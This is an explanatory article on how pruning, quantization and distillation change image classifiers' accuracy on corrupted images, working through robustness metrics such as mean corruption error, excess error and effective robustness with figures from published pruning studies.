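# How pruning, quantization and distillation change the robustness of image classifiers to corrupted images

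## What do pruning, quantization and distillation do to a network, and what is a corrupted image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Suppose an engineer wants a roadside camera to sort passing vehicles into cars, trucks and buses without sending video to a server. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has over 23 million weights and fills more than 95 MB of memory (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*). The camera's chip may have much less to spare, and the smallest chips often have only a few hundred kilobytes (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025, *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*). The engineer therefore shrinks the network,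 tests it on clear daytime photographs, finds almost no loss of accuracy, and installs it. But the camera will also produce grainy frames on dark evenings and hazy ones in fog, and the test included neither.

The daytime test measured clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. It did not show whether the small network handles grain and fog as well as the large one would have. That may depend on how the engineer shrank the network. The three common methods are pruning, which removes weights; quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

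### Pruning

A trained network is a function $f(x; W)$ of an image $x$ and its weights $W$. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, define pruning as the step from there to

$$f(x; M \odot W'),$$

where $M$ is a mask with a 0 or a 1 for every weight and $\odot$ multiplies mask and weights entry by entry. A weight with a 0 in the mask drops out of the computation. The prime on $W'$ is there because the surviving weights usually change too.

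Nearly all of the methods in their survey of 81 papers follow one loop:

1. Train the full network until it stops improving.
2. Give every weight a score.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero.
4. Train again with those zeros held in place, so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss. Often, go back to step 2.

A common score is the weight's absolute value, on the assumption that a weight close to zero contributes little. For the five weights −0.50, −0.12, 0.03, 0.31 and 1.00, removing the two smallest in absolute value gives the mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, here 40%, and a network with no weights removed is called dense. Some methods rank the weights within each layer. Others rank them across the whole network, so some layers can lose far more weights than others. Methods also differ in when they prune. Some prune gradually during a single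 training run, and some prune before training starts. Others rewind the network to an earlier state before retraining it, or keep it sparse throughout training while changing which connections are active.

Blalock and colleagues found repeated evidence that pruning can shrink networks a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy. But nearly all of the papers they reviewed measured accuracy on standard classification tests, which use uncorrupted images.

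How much pruning speeds up a network depends on which weights it removes. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a filter (a small grid of weights that slides across the image and detects one pattern) or a channel (the map of responses that a filter produces). This leaves an ordinary but narrower network, which any chip can run faster. Unstructured pruning removes single weights wherever they lie. The grid of weights stays the same size, with zeros in place of the removed weights, so the network does not necessarily run faster.

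Ordinary chips gain little speed from the zeros that unstructured pruning leaves among the weights. A graphics processor multiplies large blocks of numbers at once, and a zero inside a block takes as long to multiply as any other number. To skip the zeros, software has to store the position of each surviving weight and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, write in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that recording the column of an 8-bit weight can take another 16 bits or more. They report that unstructured pruning often gives a negligible speedup, and sometimes slows the network down, even with 95% of the weights removed. Structured pruning does increase speed but loses more accuracy. In one result they cite, removing channels made ResNet-50 twice as fast and lowered its accuracy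 by close to 1.5%.

NVIDIA's compromise is a pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Because the pattern is regular, two bits are enough to record each remaining weight's position in its group. Four 16-bit weights then take 36 bits of storage instead of 64, and NVIDIA chips from the Ampere generation onwards can multiply such matrices at up to twice the dense rate. Chips without that circuitry don't get this speedup. A network with 90% unstructured sparsity may therefore be much smaller to store but no faster to run.

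### Quantization

Training usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces them with integers of a smaller bit width, the number of bits that each value takes up. The standard scheme, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) of Qualcomm set it out in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, needs a scale $s$ (the distance between neighbouring levels) and a zero-point $z$ (the integer that stands for exactly zero). A real number $x$ becomes

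$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z;\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right),$$

where $b$ is the bit width and "clamp" moves anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above $2^b - 1$ down to it. The value that the network then effectively uses is

$$\hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z).$$

The same five weights run from −0.50 to 1.00, a range of 1.5. Eight bits give 256 levels, a scale of 1.5/255, or about 0.0059, and a zero-point of 85. Four bits give 16 levels, a scale of 0.1 and a zero-point of 5. Two bits give 4 levels, a scale of 0.5 and a zero-point of 1. At four bits, 0.31 divided by 0.1 is 3.1, which rounds to 3. Adding the zero-point gives the stored integer 8, which decodes to 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3.

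| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.500 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.12 | −0.118 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.312 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At eight bits, quantization changes the weights in the third decimal place. At two bits, it changes the 0.31 weight by more than half its value. It also rounds the two smallest weights to zero, the same two that pruning removed above, so very coarse quantization prunes the network as a side effect.

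Quantization causes errors through both rounding and clipping. If a single weight of 4.00 is added to the list, the range grows to 4.5, so the four-bit scale triples to 0.3 and the other weights are rounded more coarsely. The engineer can instead keep the old range and clip the outlier to 1.00. Choosing the range, which is called calibration, therefore means trading rounding error against clipping error. This is fairly easy for weights, since they are all known in advance. But networks on small devices usually quantize their activations too (the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next), and those depend on the picture, so their range has to come from sample images or from an estimate.

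Quantizing from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4, which would shrink ResNet-50 from 95 MB to about 24 MB. According to Nagel and colleagues, it also cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Abushahla and colleagues report that one multiply-and-add uses roughly a twentieth as much energy in 8-bit integers as in floating point.

A network can be quantized in two ways. Post-training quantization (PTQ) lowers the precision of a finished network without retraining the weights. It needs little or no data, and Nagel and colleagues consider it sufficient in most cases for 8-bit networks with close to the original accuracy. Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds values in the forward pass during training, so the loss includes the error from rounding and the weights adjust to reduce it. Rounding has no useful slope for the training algorithm to follow, so QAT usually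 computes gradients as if the rounding step were absent. QAT needs labelled data and more effort than PTQ, but it generally gives better accuracy at low bit widths. Two networks described as "4-bit" in the literature can therefore differ considerably, depending on whether they were trained with rounding or only rounded afterwards.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which popularized the method, is based on the observation that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still far larger than the one it gives to a carrot. An ordinary label ("BMW") doesn't include these probabilities.

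The trouble is that these small probabilities are often too small to influence training, so distillation inflates them. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T = 4$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The ranking is the same, but the differences between the wrong answers are now large enough for the student to learn from.

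The student trains on two targets at once, the softened teacher outputs and the true labels. In the form that *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) uses, with $z^{t}$ for the teacher's logits, $z^{s}$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\, \text{CE}(z^{s}, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, T^2\, \text{KL}\left(\sigma(z^{t}/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z^{s}/T)\right).$$

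Here $\sigma$ is the softmax. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. The weight on the cross-entropy term is $\alpha$; the retinopathy study mainly used 0.3, leaving 70% of the weight on the teacher term. Raising the temperature $T$ shrinks the teacher term's gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, so that term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate.

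In the 2015 paper's first experiment, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. Only the large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, but some of the benefit seems to have carried over to the smaller one. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network was trained without any regularization (measures against overfitting).

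A student is a new network with its own weights and possibly a different architecture from its teacher, and only the teacher's outputs connect the two. A pruned or quantized model normally keeps its parent's layers and starts from its parent's weights, though retraining may then move them far from those values. Pruning before training is an exception, since there is no trained parent. The natural baseline for a pruned or quantized model is therefore its parent, while a student has two baselines: the teacher and the same small architecture trained without a teacher. A student can easily beat the second while falling well short of the first.

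Engineers also combine the methods. *Deep Compression*, an early and influential example, used pruning, quantization, weight sharing and a compact file encoding to reduce memory by up to 49 times, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025).

### Corrupted images

A common corruption is a degradation of an image that nobody designed to fool the classifier. The standard test of its effects is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that apply 15 kinds of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

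| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the graininess of light itself; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; frosted panes; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on the lens; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour; local stretching; enlarged low-resolution images; lossy compression |

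Each corruption comes at five severities, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption between images, so that no two images get the same fog. The families are a convenience, and other papers group the corruptions differently. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), for example, puts brightness in the digital family. The corrupted images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

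Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use these 15 corruptions only for testing and to train on clean ImageNet, with other data or other distortions if they like. Earlier studies had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not generalize to other kinds, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would mostly show that the network had seen them before. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

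CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C corrupt the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the same way. These datasets contain 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Many compression experiments use the CIFAR versions because they take much less computation to run. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruptions in them, the main 15 plus the four extras, so two papers that report an average on CIFAR-10-C may have averaged over different sets of corruptions.

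That average is corruption accuracy, the share of corrupted test images that a network classifies correctly across the stated corruptions and severities. Many papers instead report mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of a reference model.

Adversarial perturbations differ from corruptions in that an attacker designs them for a particular network and picture. They are small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that cause the network to produce a wrong label. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over damage that doesn't depend on the network, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change an attacker can find. The two don't always improve together. Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still reduced by 41% the rate at which one network's predictions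 flipped under slight, ordinary changes such as noise, blur and snow.

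## How can one tell whether compression costs more on corrupted images than on clean ones?

Compressed networks usually lose a little accuracy on clean images, so a drop in accuracy on corrupted images may only mean that the network is slightly worse at everything. To conclude that compression has made the network more fragile, one has to find a larger drop on corrupted images than on clean ones. There are several reasonable ways to define "larger", and they can lead to different conclusions about the same two networks.

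In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared the accuracy of a dense ResNet-50 with that of one pruned to 90% sparsity on a dozen ImageNet-C corruptions. Each accuracy on corrupted images is an average over the five severity levels. The last three columns below are calculated here from the paper's accuracies.

| Test images | Dense accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop | Rise in error |
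|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 72.60% | 4.1 | 5% | 17% |
| Glass blur | 40.89% | 36.87% | 4.0 | 10% | 7% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 16.9 | 40% | 29% |

The drop in points is the dense accuracy minus the pruned accuracy. The relative drop is that difference divided by the dense accuracy, which for clean images is 4.08/76.68, or 5%. The last column is the relative increase in errors. The dense network misclassifies 23.32% of clean images and the pruned one 27.40%, which is 17% more.

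Pruning lowers accuracy by four percentage points on both clean images and images with glass blur. As a share of the dense network's accuracy, the drop is nearly twice as large on glass blur as on clean images, but as a share of its error rate, the rise is less than half as large. The dense network classifies 41 of every 100 blurred images correctly, so getting four more wrong removes a tenth of its correct answers but adds little to its 59 errors. On impulse noise, pruning does more damage than on clean images by all three measures, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used.

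The same study has a more extreme case in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers picked because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Accuracy falls from 0.89% for the dense network to 0.36% at 90% sparsity. This is a relative drop of 60% but only about half a percentage point, or one extra mistake in roughly 190 images. Relative drops mean very little when the dense network's accuracy is already close to zero.

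For the engineer with the roadside camera, the accuracy drop in percentage points is probably the most useful measure, because it gives the number of extra mislabelled vehicles per hundred frames. The relative rise in error matters more where mistakes are rare and each one has serious consequences. Readers can calculate all three measures from a paper's raw accuracies, but not from relative drops alone.

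Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, start from excess error, which is a network's error on corrupted images minus its error on clean ones. They then subtract the parent's excess error from the pruned network's:

$$\Delta = \left(E^{\text{pruned}}_{\text{corrupted}} - E^{\text{pruned}}_{\text{clean}}\right) - \left(E^{\text{parent}}_{\text{corrupted}} - E^{\text{parent}}_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

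For impulse noise in the example, this gives (74.71 − 27.40) − (57.77 − 23.32), or 12.9 points. For glass blur it gives −0.1. Rearranging the terms shows that $\Delta$ is just the corrupted drop in points minus the clean drop, so it always agrees with the "points" column of the table. A negative $\Delta$ isn't necessarily good news. A network that loses ten points on clean images and six in fog has a $\Delta$ of −4 and is worse on both. (The same paper also works with prune potential, the largest share of weights that one can remove before error on a given test set rises by more than a set margin.)

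### Mean corruption error and its two baselines

The summary measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed for ImageNet-C works with errors. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $\bar{E}_c(f)$ be the network's error averaged over the five severities. The corruption error is then

$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Dividing a classifier's error rates by AlexNet's therefore adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The average of the 15 resulting corruption errors is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually written as a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

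A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

ResNet-50 has a much lower clean error than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but its error rises slightly more on corrupted images, giving it a relative mCE of 105.0 against AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and that robustness "in itself" had barely changed.

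They also note that any baseline could replace AlexNet, and some compression papers divide by the errors of the uncompressed network. A score of 100 then means that the compressed network makes as many errors as the uncompressed one. In the example above, the pruned network's corruption error on this scale is 107 for glass blur and 129 for impulse noise, while the same ratio on clean images is 117. Readers can interpret a score only if they know which baseline the paper uses. An mCE of 80 is ordinary for a ResNet-50-sized network when the baseline is AlexNet, but it means a fifth fewer errors than before compression when the baseline is the uncompressed network.

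The two versions also weight the corruptions differently. Hooker and colleagues' dense network has an error of 30.5% on brightness and 62.8% on zoom blur. With that network as the baseline, one extra percentage point of error adds 3.3 to the brightness score and 1.6 to the zoom blur score. Parent-normalized mCE is therefore most sensitive to increases in error on the corruptions that the parent handled well.

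Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, use the uncompressed parent network as the baseline for mCE. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compressed them in 15 ways. The versions with 50% sparsity had an average mCE of 88.0, or 12% fewer errors on corrupted images than their parents, which the researchers count as better robustness. But average clean accuracy also rose, from 85.2% to 88.2%, which means about 20% fewer errors on clean images. The comparison is rough, because the mCE averages ratios and the 20% is a ratio of averages, but it suggests that these pruned networks improved less on corrupted images than on clean ones.

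Taking the dense baseline from one paper and the compressed network from another is also risky. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 misclassifies about 73.5% of glass-blurred images, while Hooker and colleagues' dense ResNet-50 misclassifies only 59.1%, although the two have nearly the same clean error. This gap is more than three times the error that 90% sparsity adds on glass blur, and it must come from some difference in training or image preparation.

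### Effective robustness

All of these measures compare two networks with different clean accuracies, and most of them correct for that by subtracting or dividing. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for it with data. They tested 204 ImageNet networks and plotted each one's accuracy on the standard test set against its accuracy on a harder set. The 78 networks with no special robustness training mostly fell close to a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the height of that line at standard accuracy $x$, then a network's effective robustness is

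$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)).$$

A network on the line has $\rho = 0$ and does as well on the hard set as one would expect from its standard accuracy. They focused mainly on seven hard sets of unmodified photographs or video frames, but they also applied the method to 38 image corruptions.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes it as

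$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b,$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the baseline networks. On the logit scale, 90% sparsity moves Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 down by 0.22 on clean images, 0.17 on glass blur and 0.77 on impulse noise. If the dense ResNet-50 lies on the line for impulse noise, the pruned one can lie on it only if $w$ is about 3.6. In other words, ordinary dense networks would have to lose accuracy on noise 3.6 times as fast as on clean images, measured in logits. For glass blur, a slope of 0.8 would be enough. Finding the actual slopes would take a set of dense networks tested on the same images.

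The line is more reliable for some corruptions than for others. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, fitted such lines to hundreds of networks and other classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For fog, clean accuracy accounts for 99% of the variation in corrupted accuracy ($R^2 = 0.99$), and changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moves a classifier along the line but not off it. A pruned network well below the fog line would therefore be unusual. For Gaussian noise, $R^2$ is only 0.44, so dense networks with equal clean accuracy already differ a lot in their accuracy on noisy images. This makes it harder to detect an effect of pruning on noise, the corruption for which pruning did the most damage in the example. The relationship is more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, and Miller and colleagues leave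 the reason open.

Miller and colleagues partly explain the noise result. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When they gave the noise the same pixel correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

The baseline also depends on which dense networks are used. Hendrycks and Dietterich made an informal comparison of this kind in 2019 with a CondenseNet, a pruned relative of DenseNet, which has a clean error of 26.3% and an AlexNet-normalized mCE of 80.8. A straight line between ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 gives an expected mCE of about 79.7 at that clean error, so the CondenseNet is about one point worse than expected. It compares well with VGG-19 with batch normalization, which has a higher mCE (81.6) despite a slightly lower clean error (25.8%). But it is much less robust than its closest relative,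 DenseNet-121, which has a clean error of 25.6% and an mCE of 73.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the CondenseNet is slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy. A fair baseline would use dense networks from the same family, trained on the same data, since the 2023 paper finds different lines for networks trained on different photo collections.

A brief literature search found no study that reports effective robustness for pruned, quantized or distilled classifiers, though one may exist. Measuring it would add little extra work to most experiments in this field, since it needs only a few dense networks of different sizes.

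Effective robustness can't replace plain accuracy. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change from the original network's accuracy on the hard set, and ask for both to be positive. On one test of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. A compressed network could likewise be above the dense line and still be less accurate on foggy images than the original network.

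### Choosing the dense network to compare with

Suppose the engineer's pruned network gets 57% of foggy frames right and its parent gets 60%. (These figures are invented.) A dense network that has had as much extra training as the pruned one gets 62%, and a dense network the same size as the pruned one gets 52%.

Comparing the pruned network with its parent shows the engineer that the swap loses three points of accuracy in fog. It doesn't show that removing weights caused the loss, because pruning usually comes with retraining. In Liebenwein and colleagues' experiments, every round of pruning repeats the whole training schedule, so after five rounds a network has trained six times as long as its parent. Comparing the pruned network with the dense network that had the extra training isolates the effect of removing weights. In the example, removing them lowered accuracy by five points, and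 the extra training recovered two. Da Silva and colleagues' result needs the same check, since they list no dense network that had the additional training their pruned ones received.

A comparison may be unfair even when both networks get the same training. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) compares dense and 95% sparse networks on ImageNet-C after shorter and longer training. The dense networks did better, but longer training helped only the sparse networks, which improved on all 19 corruptions. A comparison after a short schedule would therefore overstate how much sparsity reduces accuracy on corrupted images, because the sparse networks haven't finished learning. It seems better to train both until they stop improving, or to report the gap at several training lengths.

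Comparison with the small dense network instead shows whether compressing a large network was worthwhile at all. In the example it was, by five points. A pruned network can be clearly more fragile than the original and still be the best network that fits on the chip. Hooker and colleagues note that training a compact dense network from the start has not so far given competitive test accuracy, but they are referring to accuracy on clean images.

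A comparison at "equal size" also depends on how size is measured. Unstructured pruning may not make a network faster, so a dense network with as few weights as a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity would probably run much faster than the pruned one, and a dense network of equal speed would be much larger. For quantization, size usually means memory, so an 8-bit network is the same size as a 32-bit network with a quarter as many weights. For distillation, the small dense network is the student trained without its teacher.

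### Training runs and severities

Two networks with the same design and training data reach slightly different accuracies, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the images. This randomness alone can produce differences of a point or less. Liebenwein and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found that the spread grew as they removed more weights, and that results under noise were particularly unstable. They also tested a second, separately trained dense network, which shows roughly how much two dense networks differ. *A Winning Hand* (2021) trains five dense networks per architecture and compares pruned ones with their average. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each sparsity for their clean results; for the corrupted ones, their paper gives the number as 50 in one place and five in another.

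The difference in excess error, $\Delta$, is especially noisy because it combines four accuracies. If each accuracy varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging three runs reduces that to about 0.6, which is still too large to reliably distinguish a $\Delta$ of 1 point from zero. The true standard deviation may be smaller, because the four accuracies are unlikely to be independent: a run that does well on clean images probably also does well on corrupted ones. Da Silva and colleagues' standard deviations can't be used to estimate this noise, since they describe the spread between three architectures, not between runs.

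Studies also use different severities. Hooker and colleagues average all five, Liebenwein and colleagues use only the third, and *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* uses only the mildest. These are effectively three different tests, even when all are called ImageNet-C. An average can also hide how the loss varies with severity. A network that loses one point of accuracy at each of the first four severities and 16 at the fifth has the same average loss as one that loses four points at every severity. The first would suit a camera rarely used in thick fog, and the second might suit one often used in it. At the highest severities the dense network may be failing too, which leaves less accuracy for compression to remove and lowers the average gap.

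Averaging over corruptions raises the same problem. Hooker and colleagues' network at 90% sparsity loses 4.1 points on clean images and an average of 7.3 points over the 12 corruptions they list. Most of the difference comes from the three kinds of noise, on which the network loses an average of 14.2 points, compared with 5.1 on the other nine corruptions.

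## Do pruned networks lose more accuracy on corrupted images?

Hooker and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) and Liebenwein and colleagues (2021) raised the concern that pruning makes image classifiers fragile. Both groups found pruned networks that had lost little accuracy on clean images but much more on some corruptions. Researchers have since contested this with further experiments, and even in the original results the loss varies a great deal with the corruption, the network and the sparsity.

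### Gradual pruning of ResNet-50

Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights step by step during a single training run. Removed weights kept receiving updates, so a weight that proved useful could be restored. The dense and pruned networks all trained for 32,000 steps, or about 90 passes through ImageNet, without corrupted images. Because they trained for equally long, the comparison is fairer than one between a dense network and a pruned copy that was trained further.

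The table gives the dense accuracy and the percentage points lost at 70% and 90% sparsity, calculated from the paper's accuracies. The corruption figures are averages over all five severities.

| Test images | Dense accuracy | Points lost at 70% sparsity | Points lost at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 4.3 | 16.9 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 3.4 | 12.6 |
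| Pixelation | 57.3% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| JPEG | 65.8% | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Elastic | 57.1% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Clean | 76.7% | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Glass blur | 40.9% | 2.1 | 4.0 |

At both 70% and 90% sparsity, pruned networks lose far more accuracy on noisy images than on clean images or those with other corruptions. At 70%, they lose an average of 3.9 points on the three kinds of noise, more than twice the loss on clean images. At 90%, they lose three and a half times as much on noise as on clean images. On the other nine corruptions, they lose an average of 2.0 points at 70% sparsity, and at both levels they lose only slightly more than on clean images.

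As with glass blur alone, whether pruning does more damage on those nine corruptions than on clean images depends on the measure. At 90% sparsity, the network loses about 10% of its correct answers on the corrupted images, compared with 5% on clean images. But its errors rise by 11% on the corrupted images, compared with 17% on clean images.

For the engineer with the roadside camera, these figures suggest that 70% sparsity is fairly safe in fog, where it reduces accuracy about as much as in clear weather. If the grain in evening frames resembles Gaussian noise, 70% sparsity would reduce accuracy twice as much on those frames as on clear ones, and 90% sparsity would reduce it three times as much. A small network sorting three kinds of vehicle may behave differently from a ResNet-50 sorting a thousand kinds of object.

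Hooker and colleagues write that shot noise causes the largest relative drop, 40%, but their table gives that figure for impulse noise and 30% for shot noise. They also write that brightness causes the smallest relative drop, although the drop for elastic distortion is slightly smaller. They report using 16 corruptions, but the table lists 12. It omits motion blur, snow and frost, which are among the standard 15 and are all likely to affect a roadside camera's images. It is also uncertain how many networks each figure averages. None of these problems undermines the result for noise, because a gap of ten points is much larger than the usual variation between training runs. The uncertainty about averaging matters more for the other corruptions, where the gap is about one point.

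The same paper tests three forms of post-training quantization, but only on clean images, so its conclusion that quantization does less harm than heavy pruning doesn't extend to ImageNet-C.

Even the dense network gets under 1% of the photographs in ImageNet-A right. Hooker and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, and this is more informative because it starts higher. At 90% sparsity it fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, or 3.1 points, while clean top-5 accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Pruning therefore causes some extra loss on difficult photographs too, but in points it is much smaller than the loss on noise.

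### How much can one remove before corruptions start to matter?

Liebenwein and colleagues set an acceptable accuracy loss and looked for the highest sparsity that stayed within it, rather than fixing the sparsity and measuring the loss.

They started with a fully trained network and alternated between pruning it and repeating the whole training schedule. This method, called learning rate rewinding, returns to the large steps of early training in each round but keeps the current weights. If every round removed a fifth of the remaining weights, sparsity would rise from 20% to 36%, 49%, 59% and so on. One run therefore produces a series of increasingly sparse networks, all derived from the same original network.

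The prune potential on a set of test images $D$ is the highest sparsity $s$ in the series at which the pruned network makes at most half a percentage point more errors than its parent:

$$P(D) = \max\left\{\, s : E_D^{\text{pruned}}(s) - E_D^{\text{parent}} \le 0.5 \,\right\}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the parent network misclassifies 20.0% of foggy images, and versions pruned to 36%, 59% and 79% sparsity misclassify 19.8%, 20.4% and 21.1%. The prune potential in fog is then 59%, the highest sparsity at which the error rate is no more than half a percentage point above the parent's. A prune potential of zero means that none of the pruned networks met this limit.

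They measured the potential separately for each corruption, at severity 3 of 5. The table shows their results for the simplest forms of weight pruning and filter pruning. The weight pruning method removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, and the filter pruning method removes the filters with the smallest weights in each layer. ResNet18 and ResNet101 were trained on ImageNet and the other networks on CIFAR-10. "Average" is the mean over corruptions, and "lowest" is the potential on the worst corruption.

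| Network | Weights: clean | Weights: average | Weights: lowest | Filters: clean | Filters: average | Filters: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 55.3% | 0% |
| ResNet56 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% | 86.6% | 64.8% | 0% |
| ResNet110 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% | 88.1% | 68.5% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 66.3% | 0% |
| DenseNet22 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% | 47.4% | 58.2% | 9.6% |
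| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.7% | 36.6% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | 53.1% | 33.5% | 0% |

With weight pruning, the average potential on corrupted images is 12 to 22 points below the clean potential for five of the eight networks and less than 5 points below it for the other three. Differences in sparsity can be misleading near 100%, because memory use depends on the weights that remain. VGG16 keeps 2.0% of its weights at its clean potential and 19.1%, almost ten times as many, at its average potential on corrupted images. The potential of WRN16-8, a wide and fairly shallow network, drops by only 2.3 points, which Liebenwein and colleagues regard as stable. But the number of weights it keeps still more than doubles, about the same increase as for ResNet20.

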